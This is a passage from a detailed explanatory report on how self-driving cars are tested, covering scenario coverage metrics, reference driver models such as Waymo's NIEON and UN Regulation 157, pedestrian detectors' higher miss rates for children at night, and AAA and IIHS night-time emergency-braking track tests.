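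For the child scenario, testers could sensibly run a few hundred thousand combinations in simulation and then repeat perhaps fifty on a track, including some where the simulated car barely stopped in time. If the real car brakes noticeably later than the simulated one, the testers have reason to doubt the other simulated results too. Neurohr and colleagues stress that a simulation's validity depends on its models of sensors, surroundings and behaviour, and on how those models interact. Road driving can then show how often children actually appear between parked vehicles, which the testers could only assume beforehand.

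### What a coverage figure measures

De Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, reviewed the measures that testers use to judge a set of scenarios. They wrote it for SUNRISE, a European project that developed a framework for assessing automated vehicles. The review took no measurements of its own, but it sorted the existing ones into six types, partly because documents such as the standard ISO 34502 rely on similar ideas:

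| Type of metric | What it measures | Example from the child scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | whether a description contains everything the test needs | whether it gives the colour of her jacket |
| Coverage | how much of the ODD, or of a dataset, the scenarios address | whether any test has a child in the dark |
| Criticality | how dangerous the situation is | the seconds left before a collision |
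| Diversity or dissimilarity | how much scenarios differ | whether two tests differ only in the parked vehicle's paint |
| Exposure | how often the situation occurs | encounters per hour of driving |
| Complexity | how difficult the situation is for a driver or an ADS | the number of other people and vehicles moving nearby |

A set of scenarios could cover the whole operational design domain (ODD) and still be incomplete, because it omits details that the simulator needs to run them. Completeness also depends on the system being tested. A camera-based system may react differently to a black jacket and a white one, so its scenarios need to specify the colour, but scenarios for a system that ignores colour can leave it out.

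According to earlier work by Alexander and co-authors that the review discusses, a useful coverage measure is a percentage that can realistically reach 100%. Kilometres driven do not qualify because a fleet can always drive more, and neither does the number of failures found, because nobody knows the total.

The simplest coverage measure uses ODD attributes. Engineers turn the ODD into tags such as "night", "child" and "parked vehicles", then count how many tags appear in at least one scenario. This can show, for instance, that a company has no tests in fog. But the score is the same whether one scenario contains all three tags or three separate scenarios contain one each.

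Parameter coverage measures how much of a logical scenario's parameter ranges the tests have used. De Gelder and colleagues describe one method that treats each continuous parameter separately, so five tests could cover every value in the table of ten parameters. Another method treats each scenario as filling a small region around its point in the parameter space and adds up these regions. It then uses the rate at which new scenarios add to the filled space to estimate the total that could be filled. This method accounts for combinations of parameter values, but the estimated coverage can reach 100% only with infinite data.

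Testers can also measure how well their scenarios cover a recording. If the scenarios extracted from a ten-minute drive account for eight minutes of it, they cover 80% of the time. The remaining two minutes may show an empty road or a child waiting at the kerb. De Gelder and colleagues therefore also describe measures of what share of the relevant road users appear in the scenarios, and of whether they appear at the moments when they matter. Testers have to write rules in advance for who counts as relevant, and a rule that includes only people already in the road would exclude the child.

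Other researchers have measured coverage of the software itself. Neuron coverage is the share of units in a neural network that the tests have activated. It has no direct connection to situations on the street, so a tester could not tell from a high figure whether any test involved a child.

### Counting scenario types in recorded driving

A large fleet records far more driving than people can label. Researchers from Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro tried to automate the labeling in *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025). They checked 90,000 scenes from an autonomous fleet, each 5 to 15 seconds long, for 68 types of conflict, such as a vehicle turning across another's path. The types came from a large American study of human driving.

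A large vision-language model, which processes both images and text, was trained to label the scenes, and a much smaller model was then trained to imitate it. The small model took about 7 seconds per scene, compared with 69 for the large one and 10 to 15 minutes for a person. On 2,000 test scenes, the small model scored 0.80 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. Most of the labels it was scored against came from an automated tool, so the score mainly measures agreement with that tool.

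For 45 of the 68 conflict types, the split between scenes with and without the conflict was more uneven than 70 to 30. Taken literally, this means each of the other 23 types appears in at least 30% of scenes, so an average scene of about ten seconds would contain some seven types of conflict. That seems a lot even for scenes chosen because something interesting happened, and it suggests the tool applied its labels too loosely, which would make the fleet's coverage look better than it is.

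Measured coverage also depends on which types are listed. Yildiz and colleagues left out the original study's group of single-driver incidents, which includes leaving the road, so a fleet could have examples of all 68 types and no recording of a car running off an empty road.

### Coverage as a graph

Lists of parameters are awkward when the number of vehicles varies between scenes. Mühlenstädt and Bause instead represent each scene as a graph whose points are road users. Each line joins two road users and records whether one is ahead of, behind or beside the other, or travelling in the opposite direction, and how far apart they are along the road.

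One study defined 18 small patterns, called archetypes. One is a "cut-out" at an intersection, in which a vehicle moves out of the lane. A program then searched for each pattern inside the larger graph of every scene. This lets testers find a cut-out regardless of how many vehicles are in the scene.

They compared 17,000 scenes from Argoverse 2, a set of recordings from test cars in six American cities, with 2,050 scenes that they generated in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The overall node coverage, apparently the share of road users who fitted at least one archetype, was 62%. Comparing the two sets told them more:

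| Archetype | Recorded scenes | Simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-out at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Opposite traffic at an intersection | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| One vehicle simply following another | 31.8% | 42.3% |

The simulated set had too few complicated intersections and too much simple following. Even when an archetype appeared in both sets, the simulated vehicles seldom drove at some speeds common in the recordings, particularly 12 to 15 m/s in one lane-change situation. A developer who tested only on the simulated scenes might have reported thousands of successful runs without noticing these gaps.

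The comparison did not test any driving software, so it cannot show whether the missing scenes would have led to failures. Mühlenstädt and Bause wrote the script that produced the simulated traffic, and a better script could add the missing scenes, so the gaps are not a fault of CARLA itself. None of the 18 archetypes describes a pedestrian crossing the road, so a simulation could match the recordings on all 18 and still not contain the child.

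### Why 100% coverage is always relative to a list

The graph study's missing pedestrian is an example of a general problem with coverage figures, which are fractions whose denominators include only what someone chose to count. The table for the child scenario has ten parameters, but the headlights of oncoming cars are not one of them. If the simulator leaves those headlights off by default, they will be off in all 9,765,625 runs, and the testers will reach 100% coverage without testing whether glare hides the child.

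Neurohr and colleagues warn that a set of scenarios that is complete when engineers write it may be incomplete by the time the car goes into service. Electric scooters, for instance, appeared on many streets within a few months.

Even if every relevant parameter is included, a grid of values can miss a narrow range in which the car fails. Suppose a car 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide is travelling at 50 km/h when a child appears 40 metres ahead, and she has to cover 3.5 metres to reach the car's path. The car's perception software never detects her, so the car doesn't brake. Its front bumper reaches her line of travel after 2.9 seconds, and its rear bumper clears it after 3.2 seconds.

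At 1 m/s, the child has covered only 3.2 metres by the time the car has finished passing in front of her. At 2 m/s, she clears its path just over a tenth of a second before it arrives, and at 3, 4 and 5 m/s she clears it sooner. The car therefore avoids a collision at all five speeds in the table, although it never detected her. It would hit her if she crossed at any speed between about 1.1 and 1.9 m/s.

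A tester who recorded how close the car came to the pedestrian would notice that something was wrong, but one who recorded only collisions would mark all five tests as passed. Testing more speeds would help here, though it would take more tests, and a finer grid can still miss a narrower range of speeds where the car has problems. Engineers often assume that small changes in a scenario cause only small changes in what the car does, so they can use the results at 1 and 2 m/s to predict what happens at 1.5 m/s. Neurohr and colleagues point out that this assumption is hard to justify for learned perception software, which can change its classification of an object after a tiny change in its input.

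### When a covered scenario counts as evidence

Li and colleagues argue that many test methods claim coverage without establishing when their results are valid. The car that never brakes illustrates one of their objections, which they call false acceptance. They propose counting a test only if the car would fail it without changing its behaviour. By that standard, none of the five passes counts, because a car with its sensors switched off would also have passed.

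The opposite error is false rejection, in which a car fails a test that no car could pass. In 6 of the 25 combinations of speed and distance in the table, a car with the brakes described earlier (half a second to engage, then slowing by 7 metres per second every second) cannot stop before reaching the child, even on a dry road. Some automated methods produce many of these unfair tests. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 192 simulated crashes from one such tool, which attributed 151 of them to the other vehicles.

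Simply deleting the six combinations would be a mistake, though. A careful driver might have slowed down beside the parked vehicles before seeing anyone, so the fault may lie in the speed at which the scenario begins. Whether it is fair to count a failure against the car therefore depends on what testers can expect of a careful driver.

Li and colleagues also want tests to assume that other road users obey traffic rules. This excludes many absurd crashes, but a strict reading would also exclude a child who runs into the road without the right of way, which self-driving cars will encounter in real traffic.

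Tests may also be less varied than their number suggests. One tool generated 330 scenarios, of which 52 ended in accidents. Only four of the 52 were distinct, and the other 48 repeated them with changes that didn't affect how the car drove. Measures of dissimilarity can help remove such duplicates, as long as they compare features that affect the car's driving. A measure based on raw parameter values might treat two tests as different because of a vehicle parked on the far side of the street.

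Finally, a coverage claim assumes that a car that passes a scenario once would pass it again. This depends partly on what Li and colleagues call determinacy. If the car completes a manoeuvre safely from a given starting point, it should also complete it safely when the test begins partway through. For example, if the car notices the child at 40 metres and stops in time, it should also stop in time when the test starts at 30 metres, at the speed it had reached by then. Most of the eight autopilots they tested failed this requirement, the one about easier versions of a hard test, or both. For such an autopilot, a pass in one run may not predict the result of the next.

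### What structured coverage is good for

Because of these objections, a high coverage figure is weak evidence of safety, but a low one is much more informative. If a company's cars drive at night and its tests include no children in the dark, its testing has a gap, regardless of any statistical assumptions. Low figures still need some interpretation. De Gelder and colleagues point out that a set of scenarios may lack rain in tunnels because it does not rain there.

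Without a structured list of what to test, testers may not notice what is missing. Li and colleagues mention that CARLA's ten built-in maps contain only two roundabouts, so a tester who picks routes at random will seldom test one. A tester whose list includes roundabouts can choose a route through one.

A list of scenario classes also lets outsiders challenge specific omissions. Neurohr and colleagues ask developers either to show that their classes are complete or to give a reason for each class they leave out. An auditor can use the list to ask why no test included oncoming headlights, a gap that would not be visible from a claim that the car had passed 10 million tests. The company can then add the missing scenarios to the list, rerun the tests and use the new scenarios to test every later version of its software.

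## Judging a test against a careful human driver

Testers often compare a self-driving car with a reference driver model, a mathematical model of how a careful, attentive person would respond in the same situation. They do this because they can't require the car to avoid every collision in a worst-case test, where some collisions are unavoidable for any car. Leaving out those scenarios would hide the difference between a car that hits a child at 5 mph and one that hits her at 25 mph.

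### How hard the car hits

The speed at impact is

v_i = √(v² − 2a(d − vt))

Here v is the car's speed when the child appears, d is the distance to her, a is the deceleration under braking, and t is the response time, from her appearance until the brakes take hold. The car covers vt metres before it begins to slow, which leaves d − vt metres for braking, and each metre of braking reduces the square of the speed by 2a. If the quantity under the root is zero or less, the car stops in time. If vt is greater than d, the car reaches the child before the brakes act and hits her at full speed.

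Suppose the child appears 10 metres ahead and the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. At 25 mph (40 km/h, or 11.2 m/s), a car that responds in half a second travels 5.6 metres before braking and has 4.4 metres left. It hits her at √(124.9 − 61.8) = 7.9 m/s, or about 18 mph. A car that takes one second to respond travels 11.2 metres before braking, so it hits her at 25 mph. At 15 mph, the car stops in time in both cases, but with only about 8 centimetres to spare if it takes one second to respond.

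| Speed when she appears | Instant response | 0.5 seconds | 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | stops | stops | stops |
| 20 mph | stops | hits at 4 mph | hits at 18 mph |
| 25 mph | stops | hits at 18 mph | hits at 25 mph |
| 30 mph | hits at 14 mph | hits at 26 mph | hits at 30 mph |

For a driver going 25 mph who takes a second to respond, driving 5 mph slower would lower the impact speed about as much as responding half a second sooner. At 30 mph, braking cannot prevent this collision, however fast the response. At 25 mph it can, but only if the brakes take hold within a tenth of a second, which no person can manage. At 15 mph, almost any attentive driver would stop in time.

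### The competent driver in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on highways. It includes a model of a "competent and careful" driver for three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, or the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one. Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that simulating an attentive driver in these situations shows the conditions under which the system must avoid a collision.

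*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes how the model handles a cut-in. The model driver does not react until the other vehicle is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. It brakes only if the vehicles would collide within 2 seconds at their current speeds. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 metres per second squared, and the model driver never steers.

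For example, suppose the car is closing on a slower vehicle at 10 m/s when that vehicle starts to cut in. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the model driver begins to brake, and by about 9.5 metres more before the two speeds match. The model driver therefore avoids a collision only if the cut-in starts more than about 21 metres ahead, and a system that collides when it starts closer than that has done no worse than the model.

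Olleja and colleagues checked the model against 38 near-crashes from an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers' driving. In each, another vehicle had cut in and the volunteer had braked in time. They removed the volunteer's braking from the reconstruction, kept the car at a constant speed and let the model take over. The model generally braked later than the volunteers had, and it crashed in three cases. An automated driving system could therefore match the benchmark and still crash in a situation where a real driver had avoided a crash.

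The regulation's second model brakes gently at a distant threat and harder at a close one. It usually braked much earlier than the volunteers, perhaps because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. Olleja and colleagues conclude that both models need substantial improvement before they belong in a regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposed text for newer UN rules under which manufacturers would be asked to explain how they define a competent and careful driver, with no single approach presumed to be better.

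### Waymo's driver who never looks away

Waymo's NIEON model, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict", represents a sober driver who is always looking at the danger. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo say in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that no such driver exists, since everyone looks away from the road at times.

They also argue against a fixed reaction time like the one in Regulation 157, because people respond faster to some events than to others. A car that runs a red light is an obvious danger at once, while a car that creeps out of a side road becomes one gradually. In NIEON, response time increases linearly with the time between the first surprising sign and the point at which the danger is clear. Waymo fitted this relationship to recordings of drivers whose eyes were on the road. Analysts mark the two moments by hand following written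 rules, so some judgement remains.

NIEON then brakes at up to 8.3 metres per second squared, reaching that level in under 0.3 seconds. The simulation runs braking alone, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right, and counts the best outcome. This makes the benchmark stricter, because a person has to pick one manoeuvre without knowing how it will turn out.

### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

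*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), a paper by Waymo's staff, describes how the company used NIEON before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Waymo tested only situations in which somebody else does something surprising and the car must respond urgently. It did not test broken sensors or conflicts the car itself causes.

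The engineers listed combinations of road users, positions, manoeuvres and traffic controls, and removed those that were impossible or outside the ODD. They compared the list with crash databases, recordings of ordinary drivers and Waymo's own test drives. Many scenarios came from the company's earlier service in suburban Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's recordings showed that crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times more likely in San Francisco, so the engineers added scenarios in which somebody breaks out of a crowd. They also added a scenario in which a pedestrian jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry.

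The team limited the number of tests with collisions that NIEON could never avoid or conflicts that it always handled easily, because such tests can't distinguish a good driver from a poor one. To check the mix, they varied NIEON's response time and measured whether its collision rate changed. Where the rate hardly changed, they added more scenarios.

The final set had over 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. The team sorted them into 35 groups by type of conflict. To pass, Waymo's software had to have no more collisions than NIEON in each group, and no more collisions likely to cause serious injury. It also had to meet both conditions across all vehicle conflicts and across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. A collision counted as likely to cause serious injury if the estimated risk was at least 10% for an adult pedestrian or 1.5% for a child.

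Waymo's software passed the test, but Kusano and colleagues do not give the number of collisions for either driver, so the margin is unknown. A group result can also hide a serious failure, since the software may hit a pedestrian whom NIEON would have avoided but do better than NIEON in other scenarios in the group. Waymo considers it impractical for its software to beat NIEON in every variation. The results also do not give a crash rate, because the scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur on the road.

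The team's check on coverage is more revealing. It used 419 collisions simulated from moments in road testing when a safety driver had taken over, all in conflicts that someone else had started. After years of work on the method, the scenario set still did not cover 106 of these collisions, or 25%. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle had left a parking space or driveway in an unfamiliar way. The engineers then added the missing situations to the set.

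### Replaying fatal crashes

Scanlon and colleagues applied the same model to real fatal crashes. They requested the records of all 107 that occurred in Chandler between 2008 and 2017, and an outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them without knowing what the reconstructions were for. The researchers excluded crashes that didn't suit the test, such as those on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, which left 72. In these, they replaced one of the drivers with a simulation of Waymo's software.

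In 52 simulations, the software took the place of the driver who had started the conflict, and it avoided all 52 crashes. Much of this came from driving normally, since it does not speed or run red lights. In another 39, it took the place of the driver who had to respond. Three of those were rear-end collisions that the car in front could not prevent. Of the other 36, the software avoided 20 without any urgent manoeuvre, for example because it had slowed early. That left 16 conflicts for the comparison with NIEON:

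| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

Both drivers avoided a collision in all seven conflicts with pedestrians, cyclists and oncoming vehicles. Every remaining collision involved a vehicle turning left across the car's path. The two drivers' results differed in only two cases, and if each had been equally likely to favour either driver, there was a one-in-four chance that both would favour Waymo. The software's lower injury risk in all six of NIEON's collisions, mainly because it responded earlier, is somewhat stronger evidence. But these were six similar left-turn crashes from one city, so they provide little evidence about other situations, such as a child on an unlit street.

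Waymo's employees built the model, ran the simulations and set the response time that the company's software had to match. Scanlon and colleagues published the same figures through SAE, an engineering society, in April 2026. Publication lets other engineers examine the method, but it is not an independent repetition of the test.

### The speed that the model inherits

The most serious weakness of these comparisons is that NIEON, the model driver, takes over Waymo's car at the moment of conflict, at whatever speed the software had chosen. Suppose the software passes a row of parked vehicles at 25 mph, a child appears 10 metres ahead, and the car responds in half a second and hits her at 18 mph. If the model driver takes a full second to respond, it hits her at 25 mph, so the software scores better. A driver who had slowed to 15 mph beside the parked vehicles would have stopped in time, but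 the test doesn't include such a driver. Approaching at 30 mph would make the benchmark even easier to beat, because the model driver would have no chance of avoiding her.

This happened on a small scale in the Chandler study. In one crash, the original driver was travelling just below the speed limit. Waymo's software drove at the limit, NIEON inherited that speed, and its simulated injury risk was slightly higher than in the real crash. The inheritance can also work the other way. Kusano and colleagues describe a software version that braked earlier and harder for pedestrians than its predecessor, which changed when the reference model began its own manoeuvre and so changed the benchmark along with the car being tested. The same question arises when a company uses a modelled driver to judge a real collision, as Waymo did after one of its cars struck a child in Santa Monica.

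Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this limit and defend it as a way to measure one skill at a time. They call slowing early and keeping a safe distance "conflict avoidance", and the urgent braking or swerving that follows "collision avoidance". NIEON measures only collision avoidance. Their results suggest that conflict avoidance matters more, since early, gentle action prevented 20 of the 36 crashes, while emergency manoeuvres prevented 12. They conclude that testers also need a reference model for conflict avoidance.

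Physics alone cannot determine the approach speed for such a model, because somebody has to decide how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. To be able to stop for a child who steps out 10 metres ahead, a driver who takes one second to respond has to pass every row of parked vehicles at about 15 mph. At that speed, passing 400 metres of parked vehicles takes 60 seconds, compared with 36 at 25 mph, and the driver would still hit a child who stepped out 5 metres ahead. Recordings of how fast people usually drive past parked vehicles cannot establish how fast a careful person should drive.

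### Models that anticipate

Waymo's newer model, ReD (short for "reference driver"), is meant to cover more of the driver's behaviour. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind it, a collaboration between Waymo and Delft University of Technology. The model repeatedly predicts many possible paths for the other vehicle. At first it favours paths that obey traffic rules, but it drops this assumption once the other vehicle starts to break them. As events depart from its predictions, a measure of surprise builds up, and when that passes a threshold the model searches for a new plan. It weighs collisions and small safety margins against lost speed, harsh braking and leaving the lane.

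The researchers compared the model with human data from three situations: a vehicle ahead brakes, an oncoming vehicle crosses into the lane, and a vehicle turns into the road without giving way. They adjusted the model by hand to fit the first two, then used the same settings for the third. They report that the model closely reproduced how people responded. Reusing the settings tests generality better than fitting each situation separately.

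Waymo (2026) says that ReD can also show how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether. The three published comparisons give little support for this, because in each the other vehicle creates the emergency and the model has to escape it. None includes a pedestrian or a row of parked vehicles. The approach may still extend to the child, since Schumann and colleagues built on an earlier model that dealt with blocked views. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers could put her between the parked vehicles and measure how much the model slows down before she appears.

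## Tests at night and with children, on image datasets and test tracks

A reference driver model can show how soon a car should brake for a child, but not whether the car's sensors and software will detect her. Two kinds of test measure detection more directly. In dataset tests, researchers run perception software on labelled photographs and count the people it misses. In track tests, they drive a complete car at a dummy and record whether the car stops. Many of these tests focus on darkness. An estimated 7,318 pedestrians died on American roads in 2023, about 77% of them at night, according to *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a report by the American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs.

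### What darkness, glare and rain do to the sensors

On an unlit road, nearly all the reflected light that a car's camera records comes from the car's own headlights. Headlight beams weaken with the square of the distance, so a child 40 metres ahead receives about a quarter as much light as one 20 metres ahead. Dipped headlights also point downwards to avoid dazzling other drivers, so they light a child's shoes better than her face. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs a moving child. A child running at 3 m/s moves 9 centimetres during a 30-millisecond exposure, perhaps a third of her width.

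Glare exposes the camera to too much light. The camera can record only a limited range of brightness in one image, so if it shortens the exposure for low sun or oncoming headlights, a child in dark clothing may come out almost black. The light also scatters in the windscreen and lens, which lowers contrast across the image. Rain leaves drops on the glass, and a wet road reflects oncoming headlights towards the camera. Low visibility has contributed to crashes of Tesla cars, whose driver assistance relies on cameras.

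Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark. However, black clothing may reflect little of the laser light, and rain and fog scatter part of each pulse. The pulses also get farther apart with distance. Neighbouring rows of pulses 0.2 degrees apart are 14 centimetres apart at 40 metres, so about 8 rows hit a child 1.1 metres tall and about 13 hit an adult 1.8 metres tall.

Radar sends out microwaves with a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019) explains that radar works in any light and in most rain, snow and fog, but detects little detail. A parked van reflects far more of the signal than a child beside it. Radar can tell moving objects from still ones by their speed along its line of sight, but a child crossing directly ahead has almost the same speed in that direction as the parked vehicles.

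Thermal cameras detect the heat people give off, so they need no light. A child stands out on a cold night but less so on a hot evening, when the road and walls may be about as warm as her clothes. Ordinary glass blocks this radiation, so the camera can't sit behind the windscreen.

Most of the driver assistance systems that AAA described in 2019 combined a radar behind the grille with one or two cameras behind the windscreen. Their software had to avoid braking for people who were safely on the pavement. If the software needs the camera to confirm that a radar signal comes from a pedestrian in the car's path, the system can fail in the dark even when its radar works normally.

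### Why a child is harder to detect than an adult

A person of height H at distance d is about fH/d pixels tall in a camera image, where f is the focal length of the lens in pixels. If f is 1,500, an adult of 1.8 metres is 68 pixels tall at 40 metres, while a child of 1.1 metres is 41 pixels tall and covers about 37% of the adult's area in the image. If the software needs 68 pixels to detect either of them, it will detect the adult at 40 metres but the child only at 24 metres, which a car at 50 km/h reaches 1.1 seconds later.

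A parked car 1.5 metres tall also hides this child completely, while an adult's head shows above the roof. Prediction software can track the adult's head as he walks towards the kerb and estimate when he will step out. It has no record of the hidden child's movements, and the child may also start running or turn back without warning.

Children are scarce in the images researchers use. In one large collection of street images, two people labeled 20,115 pedestrians as adults or children and found 591 children, or 2.9%. If training images have a similar mix, the software has few examples of children to learn from.

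### Miss rates on labelled images

Those labels come from *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study by a different team from the one that tested the eight autopilots. The researchers tested eight pedestrian detectors, which are programs that draw a box around each person in a picture. Four detect many kinds of object, and four are specifically for pedestrians. The test set was 8,311 street images from four datasets, recorded in Europe and the United States by day and by night.

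The miss rate is the share of labelled people whom the detector fails to find:

miss rate = missed people / (detected people + missed people)

A person counts as detected if the detector's box and the correct box overlap enough. The area they share has to be more than half of the total area they cover together. To compare groups, the researchers calculated the miss rate separately for each one and subtracted. On average, the detectors missed 23.8% of adults and 43.9% of children:

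| | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight detectors, all images | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 points |
| Average, daytime | 18.8% | 41.3% | 22.5 points |
| Average, night | 37.7% | 63.2% | 25.5 points |
| Faster RCNN, night | 7.3% | 33.8% | 26.5 points |
| PRNet, night | 72.6% | 93.0% | 20.4 points |

All eight detectors missed significantly more children than adults. When the results are split by dataset, the difference was significant in 30 of 32 comparisons. A better detector does not necessarily close the gap. Faster RCNN, a general detector, missed far fewer people at night than PRNet, a pedestrian detector, but its miss rate for children was still almost five times its rate for adults. The average miss rates differed little by sex or skin tone, although at night the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

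The gap for all images is smaller than both the daytime gap and the night-time gap because a larger share of the adults appeared in night images, which raised their overall miss rate. The percentages imply that this share was about 26% for adults and 12% for children. If it had been 26% for both groups, the overall gap would have been about 23 points.

Li and colleagues conclude that darkness makes the bias against children worse, but their evidence is weak. The night-time percentages imply that only 71 of the children were in night images. A miss rate of 63% among 71 children has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so chance could easily explain the 3-point increase in the gap. There is much better evidence that the detectors missed a larger share of children at night than by day, and a larger share of children than of adults in both conditions.

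The researchers suggest that children are harder to find because they take up fewer pixels, and show that both children and missed pedestrians tend to have small bounding boxes. This explanation fits the geometry, but comparing children and adults of equal height in the image would test it better. Size would explain the gap in detection rates if it disappeared in that comparison, while any remaining gap might be due to a shortage of children in the training data.

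The study also leaves out the hardest cases. Its labels cover only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. With the camera in the earlier example, the height limit excludes a child more than 33 metres away. The limit on obstruction would also exclude a child whose head and shoulder show above a bonnet. Only 277 images showed rain, and too few showed fog or snow to analyse. The miss rate for a small, half-hidden child on a rainy night could therefore be much higher than the study found.

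These are also older detectors that process one picture at a time, so we can infer little about a robotaxi in 2026 from the exact figures. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested five pedestrian detectors and three versions of YOLOv12, a more recent general detector. It examined posture and hidden joints rather than age, so it neither confirms nor corrects the result for children. The detectors it tested were worse at finding people who were seen from the side, had their legs together or had straight elbows. A child crossing in front of a car is seen from the side, so part of the disadvantage for children may apply to anyone who crosses.

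### Why a missed image is not a collision

A miss rate for single pictures does not directly give a collision rate, because a car takes many pictures of the same person. Suppose a child is in view for one second before the car has to brake, and the camera takes ten pictures in that time. If the detector misses her in 63% of pictures and the misses are independent, it misses her in all ten only about 1% of the time. If it misses her because of her dark jacket, which looks the same in every picture, it may miss her in all ten 63% of the time.

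Assuming that misses are independent also widens the gap between children and adults. At the adults' night-time miss rate of 38%, ten independent misses in a row would happen about once in 17,000 attempts. The child would then be more than 100 times as likely as the adult to be missed in all ten pictures, although her miss rate in a single picture is less than twice as high. Real misses probably fall somewhere between fully independent and fully repeated, and researchers would need video to find out where.

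Some misses are also harmless. Missing a child 80 metres away matters little if the software detects her at 50. A box drawn slightly out of place around a child counts as a miss even if the car would still brake for her. Lidar may also find a child whom the camera misses. But detecting her once may not be enough, because the car may need several detections to work out where she is going.

Detectors give each box a confidence score, and a developer can also lower the miss rate without improving the detector by lowering the threshold a score must reach to count. The detector then finds more children but also produces more false alarms, which cause more needless braking. Li and colleagues couldn't calculate false alarms by group, because a box without a matching label might still contain a real pedestrian. Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their comparison at several thresholds, which shows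 whether a bias depends on the threshold chosen.

### How a track test works

A track test covers the whole system, from sensor to brake. In its 2025 tests, AAA used an adult dummy 71 inches (1.8 metres) tall with moving limbs, standing on a flat robotic platform. The car drove at 40 km/h on a dry, straight road at night, with dipped headlights and no street lighting. The dummy started 4 metres to the side of the car's centreline and crossed at 5 km/h, timed so that the middle of the bumper would hit it if the car did not slow down. The driver released the accelerator within half a second of any warning but never touched the brake. Each car made five valid runs.

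The dummy in this test starts moving about 3.6 seconds before the impact, when the car is 40 metres away. With the brakes assumed in the earlier examples, the car needs about 14 metres to stop from 40 km/h, so it has more than two seconds to detect the dummy and decide to brake. A car that hits the dummy at full speed has therefore failed to detect it or decide to brake in time. A child who steps out between parked vehicles can leave far less time.

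### Night tests from 2019 to 2025

AAA first ran these tests in 2019, on a Chevrolet Malibu, a Honda Accord, a Tesla Model 3 and a Toyota Camry. At 20 mph, the cars avoided an adult dummy crossing the road in 40% of runs. When a child dummy darted out from between two parked vehicles, they avoided it in 11%. In another 25% of the child runs, they slowed by an average of 5.9 mph before hitting the dummy. None of the cars slowed for an adult dummy crossing just after a right turn.

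The 2019 night test used the adult dummy in the open at 25 mph, and every car hit it at full speed in every run. The tests used the child dummy only in daylight.

Three years later, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, introduced night-time ratings. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reported that 4 of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, while more than half earned only a basic score or none. One of the four was the Toyota Camry, a model that had failed every night run in the earlier tests.

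In 2025, AAA repeated its night test with newer versions of the same four models:

| Model | Collisions avoided, 2019 | Collisions avoided, 2025 | Impacts in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | none |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | one at 14 km/h |
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | one at 18 km/h, two at full speed |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 11, 21 and 35 km/h, and one at full speed |

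The cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs (60%), compared with none in 2019. However, a single run can mislead. The Accord stopped more than a metre short of the dummy in two runs and gave no warning in two others, although the testers kept conditions as similar as they could.

The Tesla's result depends partly on the driver. Its automatic brakes came on an average of 3.2 metres from the dummy, 0.38 seconds before impact, which implies that the car had already slowed to about 31 km/h. This was probably because the driver released the accelerator after the warning, which often slows an electric car. The car missed the dummy by 26 to 46 centimetres in the four successful runs, so it might have hit the dummy if the driver had ignored the warning.

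### When safety clothing makes detection worse

Reflective clothing helps human drivers see pedestrians, but it can make pedestrians harder for automatic braking systems to detect. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes a study of three 2023 models, which Autobody News' *Pedestrian Safety Gear Fails to Aid Automated Crash Prevention* identifies as the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. The pedestrian dummy wore all white, all black, black with reflective strips, or black trousers with a highly reflective jacket.

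The cars approached the crossing at 25 mph on an unlit road and under two levels of lighting, the brighter of which the federal government recommends. Safety+Health's *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi-vis clothing, IIHS says* reports that two of the three cars hit the dummy in most of their runs.

AAA tested cars with a dummy dressed either in ordinary clothes or in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, like those road workers wear. By day, the Accord and the Camry avoided the dummy in every run, whichever clothes it wore. At night, the Camry still avoided it every time. The Accord avoided it in two of five runs when the dummy wore ordinary clothes, but hit it at full speed without braking in all five runs with the reflective outfit.

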